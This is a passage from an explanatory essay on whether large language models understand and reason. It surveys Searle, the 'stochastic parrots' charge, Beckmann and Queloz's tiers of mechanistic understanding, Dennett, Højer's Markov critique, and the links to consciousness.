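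Emily Bender and her colleagues made a related charge in 2021 when they called language models "stochastic parrots". Millière and Buckner point out that the main concern was meaning rather than copying. On this view, text teaches a model the form of language but not what the words refer to. A model can use the word "tickle" correctly but has never felt a tickle. A model's ability to write new sentences therefore doesn't refute the charge. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, in which 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

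Evidence bears more on this charge than on Searle's. People wrote the training text in response to the world, so the text gives a model an indirect link to it. Some philosophers argue that further training for factual accuracy can then give the model's internal states the function of representing the world. This view would gain support if those states tracked the same fact across different wordings and guided the model's answers. But in one experiment, probes that had learned to identify true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, apparently because they had learned something that only correlates with truth.

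Requiring first-hand experience seems too strict, since people blind from birth can reason about colours. Schoolchildren can also solve equations before they can explain what the symbols mean.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) think we should ask how models understand, rather than whether they do. One of their three tiers is conceptual understanding, which a model has if it connects different appearances of the same thing. Their main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. When researchers amplified the feature, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers, including one about the most calorific food at McDonald's.

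The next tier is understanding the state of the world. A model at this tier connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. The top tier is principled understanding, where a model finds a rule that unites many facts. Beckmann and Queloz cite grokking, and measurements showing that a network's complexity rises as it memorizes and falls just as it generalizes.

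The evidence for these tiers varies in strength. The bridge feature passed a causal test, though researchers still debate how reliably the method behind it finds a model's real features. Grokking is weaker evidence of principled understanding in language models than the circuits researchers have traced, because it is best documented in small networks. Beckmann and Queloz stress that models remain very unlike people, partly because models use several mechanisms in parallel. None of this would persuade Searle, since every tier describes more symbol processing.

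### Whether "reasoning" is a useful word

Some philosophers say a system reasons if describing it that way is useful. Daniel Dennett held that we may say a chess program wants to protect its queen if this helps us predict its moves. By that standard, a model reasons to the extent that treating it as a reasoner helps us predict what it will write. Answers that change with irrelevant details count against it. Its activations don't matter, so Block's conversation machine would count as reasoning. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) go further and take such descriptions literally. They argue that if we can reliably tell that a model has answered a question, we are justified in saying it has the beliefs and intentions that answering involves.

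Højer argues that the word "reasoning" is misleading because researchers define it as logical, systematic thinking but then apply it to any output that looks like a series of steps. He describes a language model as a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the text in the context window. Training rewards likely text and doesn't enforce logic, so any logic in the output reflects regularities in the data. He prefers the term "inference", in the statistical sense of generalizing from a sample. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has similarly warned against using words such as "knows" and "thinks" too readily to describe language models.

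The complaint about loose definitions is fair, but a process that fits the Markov description can still follow an algorithm. The two-state parity machine does, even though its next state depends only on its current state and the next symbol. The parity network also shows that a network can learn a rule that training doesn't enforce.

Millière and Buckner think the case that transformers reason is weak if reasoning requires beliefs and a thinker who endorses each step. If it requires only structured, general transitions between representations, they see growing evidence that transformers can do it in principle, if not always in practice. They cite the variable-tracking network and strong results on logic and competition mathematics as support. They also cite evidence against it, namely failures on altered trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers,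 and the finding that nonsensical traces can improve answers.

### Reasoning and consciousness

None of these conditions settles by itself whether a system is conscious. A model might apply logical rules without experiencing anything, and an animal that can't follow an argument may still feel pain. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be entirely unconscious.

Some philosophers don't separate these questions so sharply. Searle later made consciousness the main target of the Chinese room, and he believed that both consciousness and understanding depend on the biology of brains or something with the same causal powers. In his 2012 paper, Boghossian describes the rain inference as a conscious, voluntary act, so anything that made exactly that kind of inference would have to be conscious.

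Philosophers who think the right computation is enough for a mind could, in principle, find evidence of consciousness in a network's activations, but they would need a theory of consciousness to know which computation to look for. According to Millière and Buckner, leading theories require features such as feedback loops and a global workspace, which most philosophers who have examined the question think standard transformers lack. Anthropic's 2026 work on word directions challenges the second claim. Biological naturalists, who tie consciousness to living bodies, would not accept any finding about computation as enough.
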